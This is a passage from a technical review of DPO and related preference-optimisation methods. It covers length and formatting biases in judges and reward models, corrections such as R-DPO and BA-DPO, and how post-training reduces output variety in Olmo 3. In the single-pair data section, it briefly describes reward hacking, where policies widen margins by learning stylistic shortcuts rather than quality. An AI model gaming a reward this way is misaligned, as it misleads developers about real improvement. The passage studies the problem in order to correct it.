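Some of this correlation is automatic, though. The log-ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence from the reference model, and each extra token adds to it on average. If DPO had only made a policy more polite, with an average gain of 0.02 per token, its 300-token answers would still have about three times the implicit reward of its 100-token answers. The doubled length of the answers is better evidence of a length bias because it doesn't depend on the implicit reward.

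On HH-RLHF at β = 0.1, answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first 10% of an epoch. The GPT-4 win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept growing. Park and colleagues suspect that the early peak comes from the judge favouring long answers, and that the policy learns to write longer answers before it learns anything more difficult.

### Penalising and normalising length

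Their remedy, R-DPO, subtracts α times the response's length from the reward in the original objective. The derivation of DPO goes through as before and gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)$$

If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer and α is 0.01, the extra term is 1, which lowers the pair's initial weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The policy therefore learns less from choices that length could explain and more from choices of the shorter response.

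At the same β, R-DPO made answers much shorter than DPO did without significantly changing the win rate. R-DPO models with a small β wrote answers about as long as those of DPO models with β = 0.5, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on HH-RLHF and nearly 15% higher on TL;DR. In a two-epoch run on HH-RLHF, R-DPO's win rate improved steadily and ended above DPO's, while its answers were little more than half as long and its KL divergence was less than 40% of DPO's.

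Length normalisation divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response. In the example with a gain of 0.02 per token, both normalised log-ratios are 0.02, so the gap between them is zero whatever the lengths of the responses. Curci and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this version works better than the original loss and reduces length bias.

Normalisation removes the advantage longer responses get from summing over more tokens, but length can still predict the label. If most chosen responses are long, then extra examples, closing summaries and a lower probability of ending the answer still help distinguish them from rejected ones. Two responses with equal normalised log-ratios can also have very different changes in probability. In the example, the 300-token response has become about 400 times as likely, and the 100-token response about 7 times as likely.

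SamPO, another correction, computes both log-ratios over the same number of randomly drawn tokens, but this doesn't determine how long the policy's answers will be. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (*BA-DPO*, 2026) trained a model of 0.5 billion parameters on MultiPref, a dataset of human judgments. Its answers averaged 421 tokens with SamPO and 385 with ordinary DPO. Yamamoto and Kawahara (*Style-Debiased DPO*, 2026) used SamPO to train a model on factual questions, and its answers shrank to two words.

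*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports more consistent reductions in output length. Its method, LD-DPO, changes how the loss computes likelihood to separate a preference for verbosity from the other preferences in the data. Outputs became 10–40% shorter while performance improved, especially in reasoning.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

Every response has a length, but few contain bold text or emojis. To isolate the effect of formatting on judges, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (*From Lists to Emojis*, 2024) took responses with a given pattern and removed only that pattern. They made 200 pairs for each pattern and recorded how often each judge preferred the original. A judge indifferent to the pattern would prefer the original 50% of the time.

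| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Zephyr-Beta, a DPO model scored by its log-ratio | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 72% | 58% | 21% |

GPT-4 favoured every pattern. This matters for DPO because developers use models like GPT-4 to label many preference datasets and then to judge the trained policy. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models, also tended to choose responses with bold text, lists and exclamation marks, though less strongly than GPT-4 did.

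The DPO model, Zephyr-Beta, is an exception. It learned from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately, and where the chosen and rejected responses differ less in format. Zhang and colleagues describe the model's bias towards links and exclamation marks as consistent with that dataset. This is true for links, but exclamation marks were slightly more common in the rejected responses (24.0%) than in the chosen ones (22.5%). The average difference between chosen and rejected responses therefore doesn't always predict what DPO learns.

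Very little biased data is enough to change a reward model. Zhang and colleagues removed every response containing a given formatting pattern (lists or bold text) from a filtered version of UltraFeedback. They then added pairs that differed only in that pattern, always marking the formatted response as chosen. Without these pairs, the reward model preferred lists 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when list pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, pairs making up 0.7% of the data raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. These pairs are like Moya and colleagues' ties, except that the formatted response always wins, whereas the winner of a tie is random. They have a large effect because their two responses differ in nothing else, and because no other pair in the filtered data contains the pattern and could counteract them.

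Zhang and colleagues tested whether the bias reaches the policy. They sampled five responses to each of 59,000 prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ranked them with one of four reward models, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and all four runs increased both, even though one of the reward models was trained on data with the formatted responses removed.

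Collecting new pairs during training made the bias stronger. Zhang and colleagues took a model that used less formatting and compared a single DPO run on 60,000 prompts with three successive rounds of 20,000. After the first round, the model was already about as biased as the one trained on all the prompts at once, and later rounds increased the bias. Fresh samples let the policy find and repeat whatever the reward model overrates. But the researchers also replaced the reference model in every round, which lets the policy drift further from its starting point, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

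Deleting formatted responses can also make a reward model less accurate when such responses are common. In a later experiment, it removed 57% of the pairs, and the reward model's accuracy on the hard chat questions of RewardBench, a test of reward models, fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. A reward model with two outputs did better. The researchers trained one output to track the number of bold words and list items, and the other to be uncorrelated with that number. When they used only the uncorrelated output, the preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy stayed about the same.

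### One strong model and one weak model

Formatting habits also identify the model that wrote a response. If all the chosen responses come from one model and all the rejected ones from another, these habits can predict the label perfectly. Developers, including the Olmo 3 team, build such data deliberately because they don't need a judge to pick the better response in each pair.

The case for doing so is the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues (2025), which holds that DPO can improve a model if the chosen responses are better than the rejected ones, even when neither comes from a model stronger than the one in training. The improvement depends on the difference in quality, or delta, as long as noise doesn't obscure it. Curci and colleagues report that in these experiments, labels based only on model size often agreed with a judge's preferences and led to comparable improvements.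 The Olmo 3 team found that size-based and judged pairs complemented each other.

Curci and colleagues argue that the noise can be systematic. Suppose that a surface feature, such as a bulleted list, appears in a share p_c of the larger model's responses and a share p_r of the smaller one's, and that the two models write independently. Someone who guesses the label from this feature alone is right when only the chosen response has it, and right half the time when both or neither have it. If the feature is more common in the chosen responses, the accuracy is

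$$p_c(1-p_r)+\tfrac12\big(p_cp_r+(1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_c-p_r)$$

Suppose a feature appears in a fraction p_c of chosen responses and p_r of rejected ones. Guessing "chosen" when the feature is present, or "rejected" if the feature is less common in chosen responses, predicts the label with accuracy ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|. With rates of 0.8 and 0.3, that is 75%. Adding prompts doesn't change this, because the same two models answer all of them.

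The average over a dataset can hide the problem. Suppose half the prompts are mathematics and half are conversation. The larger model uses lists in 80% of its mathematics responses and 30% of its conversational ones, while the smaller model does the reverse. Both models then use lists in 55% of responses overall, but a policy that recognises the kind of prompt can still use this feature to reach 75% accuracy on each kind.

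In the log-linear model, a surface feature gains no weight if it is merely correlated with quality and raters choose by quality alone. But in single-pair data, the larger model's response is labelled as preferred regardless of quality, so its style predicts the label even when both models answer correctly and equally well.

When responses come from a pool of models, the same model can write the chosen response to one prompt and the rejected response to another, so its style no longer indicates which response was chosen. Curci and colleagues show that a surface feature becomes uninformative if a judge selects by quality and the feature is unrelated to quality across the pool. If better models also tend to write longer answers, pooling doesn't remove the correlation between length and quality.

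### What happened with single-pair data

To test this, Curci and colleagues started from the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but generated new responses from one pair of models at a time, and labelled the larger model's response as chosen. They trained OLMo2-1B and six other models of up to 8 billion parameters on the original dataset and on at least one single-pair version.

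The table compares the average change in benchmark scores for the five models trained on all five pairs. The benchmarks cover instruction following, truthfulness and mathematics, plus science questions and programming for every model except OLMo2-1B. The last column shows results from a later experiment with nine generators and no judge.

| Trained model | Original data | Average of five single pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
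|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | +4.80 | −0.14 | |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The single pairs did worse for every model. A mismatch between the prompts and the trained model can't explain this, because the difference was largest for OLMo2-1B, the model the dataset was made for.

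Yet the policies learned the single-pair labels more easily. During training, reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, was about 27% higher than on the original data. Curci and colleagues interpret the higher reward accuracy and lower benchmark gains together as reward hacking, here meaning that the policy widens its margins by learning surface features.

Length is an obvious suspect in three of the five pairs:

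| Source of the pairs | Chosen response longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 55.25% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B | 81.66% | 510 |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B | 81.49% | 524 |
| Gemma2-27B and Gemma2-9B | 86.96% | 723 |
| OLMo2-7B and OLMo2-1B | 47.72% | 0 |
| OLMo2-32B and OLMo2-1B | 43.84% | −8 |

But the OLMo2 pairs have almost no length bias, and they also did worse than the original data in nearly every comparison. For those cases, Curci and colleagues looked at style on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They recorded eleven formatting features, such as boxed answers, bold text and numbered lists, and trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected responses. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, was 83% for one OLMo2 pair. It was 100% for another pair, which they selected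 as an extreme example.

This evidence is consistent with the policy exploiting style, but the classifier shows only that the shortcut exists. Nobody tested for a causal effect by training a model on the same responses with the style differences removed. Curci and colleagues consider that impractical on such a varied dataset because the relevant features differ between domains and nobody can list them in advance.

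The gap in reward accuracy could also have other causes. Curci and colleagues treat the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses as the same in both settings, but it changed when they changed the generators. A judge's labels are also noisier than those from a fixed rule, and noisy labels are harder to predict even for a policy that learns only about quality.

They therefore tested the explanation indirectly, by using more generators without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and drew the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. Middle-tier models could supply either response. Three of the four trained models improved compared with the single pairs, and all four followed instructions better, but most of the gap to the judged data remained.

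This experiment changed which models generated the responses as well as how many. A variant in the paper's appendix is a cleaner test because it mixed the models from the earlier pairs without adding new ones. Compared with the average single pair, it gained 0.24 points for Qwen2-1.5B, 0.39 for Gemma2-2B and 0.35 for Mistral-7B, and lost 0.04 for Qwen1.5-4B. Each model in that variant still wrote only chosen or only rejected responses, which may be why mixing helped so little.

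These results limit the delta learning hypothesis more than they refute it. The single pairs still produced small average gains for four of the five models in the table, and the hypothesis applies only when noise does not overwhelm the difference in quality. The comparison with the original data also does not separate the effects of two advantages, a varied pool and a judge. The most direct lesson for developers is that high reward accuracy on single-pair data is weak evidence that the policy is improving.

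### Cancelling the style signal

If the style difference is roughly the same in every pair, a developer can try to cancel it without listing its features. Yamamoto and Kawahara do this for models that have just learned new facts from a collection of documents. The chosen response is a reference answer and the rejected one is the model's own. In one of their datasets, about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, so those pairs differed mainly in style.

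Their method, Style-Debiased DPO, uses a judge model to find such pairs and reverses their labels. If a share p of the pairs contains a real factual error, each reversed pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p). With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, that weight is 2/3. The factual pairs push towards the style of the reference answers with a strength of 2, and the reversed pairs push against it with a strength of 3 × 2/3 = 2, so the style signal cancels and the factual signal remains. Reversed labels oppose the style signal from the first step, whereas the random labels in tie training only stop ties from adding to it at the start.

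The cancellation holds exactly only at the start of training and only if all pairs share the same style difference. In practice it worked well on both tasks:

| Model | Reading comprehension without the text | Facts that change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| DPO | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| Style-Debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

DPO reached 56.5% on reading comprehension with a lower learning rate, so its earlier low score was partly due to the original settings. Style-Debiased DPO averaged 58.6% over three random seeds. The results on changing facts come from a single seed.

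Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute the gain to the reversed labels, because accuracy fell from 59.2% to 55.8% without them. But the two runs had different learning rates, and at the same rate the full method scored 56.6%, only 0.8 points higher than without the reversed labels. Their loss also contains a penalty that stops correct rejected answers from becoming less likely, which may contribute to the advantage over DPO.

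Reversing the labels makes the reference answers, including their endings, less likely in most pairs. When the loss counted the end marker, the model repeated itself endlessly, so the researchers excluded the marker from the loss. Even then, 2.8% of answers reached the length limit at the best checkpoint, and 14% did by the end of training.

### Modelling the rater's bias

Ferrara and colleagues instead add the suspected bias to the model of how people choose. Their method, BA-DPO, requires the developer to declare an attribute, such as being long or containing formatting. Each annotator k has a number θ_k for how strongly they favour it, and the loss becomes

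$$-\log\sigma\big(m+\theta_k(\delta_w-\delta_l)\big)$$

Here δ is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for one without it. The extra term appears in the same place in the loss as R-DPO's length term, but its size is learned during training.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels determine only the differences between annotators, because preference data can't separate a shared bias from a legitimate taste. The shared level therefore has to be chosen, and by default BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it was under the reference model.

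They tested this first with a bias of known size. They signed each response with a name suggesting a gender and an ethnicity, and simulated sixty annotators who mostly favoured certain names. The reference model used each group of names about equally often. DPO raised the probability of a favoured group to between 0.96 and 0.99, and BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that shift. On real judgments from MultiPref, BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length:

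| Training of the 0.5-billion-parameter model | Average answer in tokens | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 |
| BA-DPO, two versions | 335 and 341 | 0.00 and 0.02 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 |

The held-out gap is the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting annotators' choices on new pairs that differ clearly in length, minus its accuracy on new pairs that don't. Ferrara and colleagues treat zero as the target and conclude that R-DPO, which has a negative gap, has reversed the bias.

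But if the annotators are biased towards length, a policy with no length bias should have a slightly negative gap, because it can't predict the choices they made because of length. Suppose that the better answer in every pair leads by 0.5 in quality and is the longer one as often as the shorter, and that annotators add 1 to the score of the longer answer. A policy that shares their bias predicts 72% of choices when lengths differ and 62% when they don't, for a gap of 0.10. An unbiased policy predicts 60% and 62%, for a gap of −0.02. R-DPO's result may therefore be closer to unbiased than it looks, and BA-DPO may have left some of the bias.

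The same judgments gave a different result for formatting. Annotators favoured formatted answers about as strongly as long ones, yet DPO raised the share of formatted answers only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues found clear increases in bold text and lists, but their pairs came from the policy itself and were labelled by a reward model. A preference in the labels evidently doesn't by itself determine how much the policy amplifies it.

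### When one correction raises another bias

Surface features tend to occur together, so correcting one can leave the others in place or even strengthen them. FsfairX, the reward model in the formatting table, has a successor trained on extra data to remove several known biases. Zhang and colleagues found that the preference for bold text fell from 95.5% in FsfairX to 77.5% in its successor, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

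R-DPO shows a similar pattern on MultiPref. At its published strength of α = 0.02, it cut answers to 138 tokens and raised the share with formatting to 70%, higher than under DPO. Ferrara and colleagues see this as pressure moving from length to formatting. But the policy had largely collapsed at that strength, so the result is weak evidence about milder corrections. At α = 0.005, formatting was about as common as under DPO.

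Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) named this effect in *Reward Bias Substitution* and gave a more controlled example. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes.

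They explain it as optimisation moving to another feature that the reward model scores highly. A simpler possibility is that hedges and explanations take up tokens, so a policy trained to be brief drops them and sounds more certain. Either way, the correction had a side effect that counting tokens would not reveal. The experiment used reinforcement learning with an explicit reward, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in DPO.

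Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every response is known. The difference appears only in what the trained policy writes. They recommend testing a correction on the outputs of at least two policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user) together with correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating another.

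## How preference optimisation reduces variety, and by how much

A policy can lose variety even when DPO works exactly as the theory intends. Suppose raters compare every pair of responses many times, no surface feature misleads them, and training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. The policy can still give almost the same answer every time, because this optimum can put nearly all the probability on a response that only a modest majority of raters prefer.

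### Preference odds to the power 1/β

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this effect for raters who disagree. If a share p of them prefers answer y to answer y′, the two rewards differ by log(p/(1 − p)) under Bradley–Terry. Putting this difference into the formula for the optimal policy gives the odds between the two answers:

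$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y'\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Take two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, and raters who prefer the first by 60 to 40. The preference odds are 1.5. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58, so the policy gives the first answer 98% of the time and the second 2%. The table shows the first answer's probability for other majorities and other values of β:

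| Raters who prefer the first answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which covers the two columns on the right.

The effects of small majorities also compound within a response. Suppose that a story involves five independent choices, such as a character's name or the ending, and that the reference model is equally likely to pick either of two options for each, which makes all 32 combinations equally likely. If raters prefer one option in each pair by 60 to 40, and the rewards for the options add up, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces the combination of preferred options 92% of the time. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence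 stories about a doctor and a close relative, it kept using the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship.

They also claim that the optimum would drop one of two synonyms almost entirely even if raters had no strong preference between them. Whether this happens depends on β and on how weak the preference is. If raters split 50 to 50, the last factor in the formula is 1, and the policy keeps the reference model's odds. If they split 52 to 48, the policy still uses both words when β is 0.1, but almost never uses one of them when β is 0.01.

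RLHF has the same optimum, so this kind of narrowing isn't specific to DPO. Slocum and colleagues trace it to the KL penalty, although removing the penalty would narrow the policy even further. Their point is that the penalty combines two terms:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which grows as the policy spreads its probability over more responses. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy produces responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. Lowering β to let the policy move away from the reference model also lowers the reward for variety.

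Whether the amplification is a fault depends on why raters disagree. On HH-RLHF, raters disagree about 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random error. In that case the amplification works like a majority vote and removes mistakes. But if a survey asks how best to reduce income inequality and 55% of people choose one of four policies, the other 45% haven't made a mistake, so a model that gives the majority answer 99% of the time misrepresents them.

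This narrowing would remain with unlimited data and perfect training, unlike the squeezing effect, which comes from individual gradient steps. Actual DPO runs can also produce it. The 60-to-40 example needs a log-ratio gap of only about 4, and in the gating experiments on Pythia-410M, ordinary DPO widened the gap by 14.5. However, most pairs have a single label, so the loss keeps widening the gap beyond what real disagreement among raters would justify. A measured loss of variety therefore reflects both the narrowness of the optimum and failures in training to reach it.

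### A preference for typical text

The labels themselves may favour conventional responses. A different Zhang and colleagues (2025), who introduced a prompting method called verbalized sampling, call this typicality bias. As Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) summarise their evidence in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, annotators choosing among equally correct responses tend to pick the one to which a base model (one that has only been pretrained) assigns the higher likelihood. Even a perfect estimate of the annotators' reward would then contain the bias.

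A short calculation shows how much a weak bias could matter. Suppose that the raters' reward is the response's quality, q, plus λ times its log-probability under the reference model. Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\lambda/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose two responses are equally good, but the reference model gives one twice the probability of the other. With λ = 0.1, raters choose the more likely response only 52% of the time. At β = 0.1, this slight preference is enough to square the reference probabilities, which are then rescaled to sum to 1. Three equally good answers that start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end at about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With λ = 0.5 and the same β, raters choose the more likely response 59% of the time, and the three answers end at about 0.95, 0.04 and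 0.004.

In the sense used earlier, typicality is a surface feature that the raters reward. But some of the apparent bias could be a preference for better writing, because two correct responses can differ in clarity, and a base model may assign a higher likelihood to the clearer one.

### What researchers measure

Researchers measure variety within a prompt by sampling many responses to it and comparing them, and variety across prompts by comparing responses to different prompts. A model that answers each question in many ways, but opens every answer with the same sentence, has high variety within prompts and lower variety across them.

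Researchers also distinguish lexical variety (variety in wording) from semantic variety (variety in meaning). "The film was dull" and "I found the movie boring" share almost no words but mean nearly the same thing, so they differ lexically much more than semantically.

An influential early study by Kirk and colleagues (2023) found, as Skobelev and colleagues report, that RLHF with PPO reduced variety in summarisation, both within and across prompts, on several lexical and semantic measures. It found no meaningful differences on instruction following, which suggests that the effect varies with the task.

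### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The most detailed recent measurements come from the open Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming, creative writing and questions on contested values. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from every model with the same settings. For their main semantic measure, they converted each response into a vector with a sentence-embedding model and averaged the cosine distance between all pairs of responses. The measure is zero when all 16 responses mean the same.

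Two of the model lines go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Think line starts with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models. The Instruct line continues from the Think model after SFT, and trains on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning traces. The table gives the average change in semantic variety at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety:

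| Model line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model and keeps 93% of its variety, but answers far fewer questions correctly.

The table compares the Instruct line's SFT stage with the base model, although that stage starts from the Think model. In training order, variety falls from 100% to 38% after SFT on the Think traces, rises to 62% after SFT on the broader Instruct data, and falls to 39% after DPO, almost the same as before the second round of SFT.

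Karouzos and colleagues attribute DPO's small effect in the Think line to the earlier collapse in variety, which left little to remove. But DPO didn't simply remove a fixed share of the remaining variety, since it removed 37% in the Instruct line and only about 11% in the Think line. Both lines end at similar levels, so variety may hardly fall below a certain point.

They also suggest that when a policy has collapsed, its chosen and rejected responses are both close to its most likely output, which makes the gradients small. This mechanism fits DPO poorly, because a pair's gradient weight depends only on its margin. Also, most of the Olmo 3 pairs came from other models, so the policy's collapse doesn't bring the two responses closer together.

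The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are results for the Instruct line, with quality measured by accuracy on the mathematics tasks and by GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts on the others:

| Task | Semantic variety before and after DPO | Quality before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 0.223 → 0.075 | 20% → 95% wins over reference summaries |
| TL;DR summaries | 0.268 → 0.202 | 72% → 70% wins over reference summaries |
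| WritingPrompts stories | 0.276 → 0.225 | 93% → 97% wins over the base model |
| MATH, algebra | 0.132 → 0.071 | 56% → 51% correct |
| MATH, geometry | 0.179 → 0.096 | 26% → 23% correct |
| GSM8K | 0.105 → 0.141 | 73% → 77% correct |

On the news summaries, variety fell but quality rose enormously. On TL;DR and the MATH problems, variety fell and quality also fell slightly, so a loss of variety does not always come with better answers.

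On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO instead raised variety by 21 percentage points of the base level, and variety also rose when only correct answers were counted. The next stage, reinforcement learning, removed 37 points. In the Think line, DPO raised variety slightly on basic Python programming (+1), MATH geometry (+3) and MATH algebra (+5). Karouzos and colleagues take these cases to mean that DPO can partly correct a distribution that SFT has made too narrow.

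### More varied words, less varied meaning

Lexical variety hardly fell, and the trained models express similar content in many different words. Karouzos and colleagues measure lexical variety by counting the distinct words and short phrases across all 16 responses, with a correction for length. In the Instruct line, this score rose during DPO on 12 of the 15 tasks. For stories from the Think line, it rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final one, while semantic variety dropped from 0.54 to 0.20.

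The size of that rise may be misleading. Base models often repeat themselves within a response, which lowers a count over all 16 responses just as repetition between responses does. The final model's higher score could therefore be partly due to less repetition within each story.

Embedding distance is also an imperfect measure, because it can fall without any loss of useful alternatives. On CRUXEval, which asks a model to predict the output of a short program, DPO cut semantic variety in the Instruct line from 0.218 to 0.068, the largest fall on any task as a share of the base model's variety. Yet the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 16 rose from 74% to 85%, so much of the lost variety must have been in wording or explanation. On MATH geometry, the share of problems with at least one correct answer fell from 61% to 55%, so the narrowing there came with a loss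 of solutions.

### Removing wrong answers or narrowing correct ones

If a base model gives one correct answer and fifteen different wrong ones, a model that always gives the correct answer has less variety, and nobody would miss the rest. To separate this from a loss of good alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues calculated semantic variety twice on six tasks, once for all responses and once for the correct ones only. They treat a fall that persists among correct responses as genuine narrowing:

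| Task | Share of the fall that persists among correct responses |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with a checkable format) | 83% |
| Three mathematics tasks | 57–64% |
| MBPP (basic Python programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | under 10% |

These shares describe post-training as a whole, so they don't show how much of the narrowing comes from DPO. For mathematics, the Instruct line's scores before and after DPO give an indication. Variety fell from 0.110 to 0.067 among correct algebra solutions and from 0.140 to 0.082 among correct geometry solutions, a drop of about 40% in both cases. Because these scores cover only correct solutions, the drop doesn't come from removing errors.

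Whether DPO reduced the variety of programs depends on the measure. During the same DPO stage, correct HumanEval and MBPP programs became more alike when compared with a code embedding model, but less alike in their syntax trees, which represent a program's structure. The HumanEval comparison with the base model is also uncertain, because that model solved few of the problems and left few correct programs to compare.

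Narrowing matters most when someone samples repeatedly. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers instead of a single answer raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the final Think model's by 0.4. The Think model gained less partly because it was right far more often to begin with, and partly because 16 nearly identical solutions provide almost no independent evidence. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the most common answer was correct less often than a single one, because the models' answers had converged on the misconception.

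### What the Olmo 3 comparison cannot separate

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines where variety collapses, but their design shows only that the two vary together. The Think and Instruct lines use the same sequence of methods with different data, but the models also already differ when DPO starts, and their preference pairs differ. The Instruct pairs include multi-turn conversations and comparisons judged by GPT models, which the Think pairs lack. Any of these differences could explain why DPO removed 23 points in one line and 4 in the other.

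Separating them would take new training runs. One run could train the Think model on the Instruct pairs after SFT. Another could replace DPO with SFT on the chosen responses alone, which would show whether the loss of variety comes from DPO's comparison of two responses or from further training on the chosen ones. The study includes neither test because it used existing checkpoints from a single model family, with one training run per stage.

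The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this format might have made their answers uniform. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning and measured the answers again. Accuracy dropped on the harder tasks, by 32 percentage points on MATH geometry, but variety didn't recover on most tasks. They infer that the loss of variety comes from the model's weights rather than from the reasoning format.

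### When a model is too varied

Researchers who compare a model with its base model assume that the base model has the right amount of variety. Skobelev and colleagues instead compare a model with the people it is supposed to represent. They measure the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. The collision ratio, R, is the model's collision probability divided by the target population's. The model repeats itself too much if R is above 1 and is too varied, or over-dispersed, if R is below 1.

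Suppose that 80% of people answer a survey question with A and 20% with B. The probability that two random people give the same answer, called the collision probability, is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. A model that answers A 95% of the time has a collision probability of 0.905, and its ratio to the human figure is 1.33. A model that answers A 60% of the time has a collision probability of 0.52 and a ratio of 0.76. Both models are wrong by a comparable amount, the first because its answers vary too little and the second because they vary too much.

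They then split the gap in collision probability into parts. If p is the target distribution and b the model's average error over repeated training runs, the expected gap is

$$\text{variance}+\|b\|^2+2\,p^{\top}b$$

The variance between runs and the squared error always increase repetition. The last term can have either sign, and is negative when the model gives too little probability to the most common answers. The over-dispersed example has only one run and so no variance. Its squared error contributes 0.08 and the last term −0.24, which gives the gap of −0.16.

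Small models trained on artificial languages were sometimes too uniform and sometimes too varied. Skobelev and colleagues also fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on human survey answers. Before this fine-tuning, three of the four were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On human solutions to programming tasks, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. SFT on more human examples moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides.

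This result concerns SFT, which aims to match the distribution of its training examples. The authors prove that the gap in collision probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so the gap shrinks to zero as the match becomes exact. DPO has no such guarantee, because its optimum raises preference odds to the power 1/β, and more preference pairs don't change that exponent. The finding still affects how to read the Olmo 3 figures, because where a base model varies more than people do, some loss of variety brings it closer to the human level.

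### Recovering variety without retraining

Verbalized sampling works around typicality bias by changing only the prompt. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then draws one from the list according to those probabilities. A model that gives the same joke whenever someone asks for one may still list several different jokes.

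The probabilities that verbalized sampling asks for may not be what makes it useful. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or slightly worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, Llama 8B reached a coverage of 92.4% with the plain prompt and 93.8% with a version that asked for probabilities. GPT-4o reached 92.8% with the plain prompt and 87.2% with probabilities. Karouzos and colleagues argue that changes at inference can't fully restore variety, but they tested this by suppressing the reasoning, which is a much narrower test than asking for a list.

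Another option is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities at every position, including those where only one token makes sense. In the examples from Slocum and colleagues, a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 wrote one story about a doctor that began normally and then turned into fragments of code and random names.

### Separate control of entropy and reference fit

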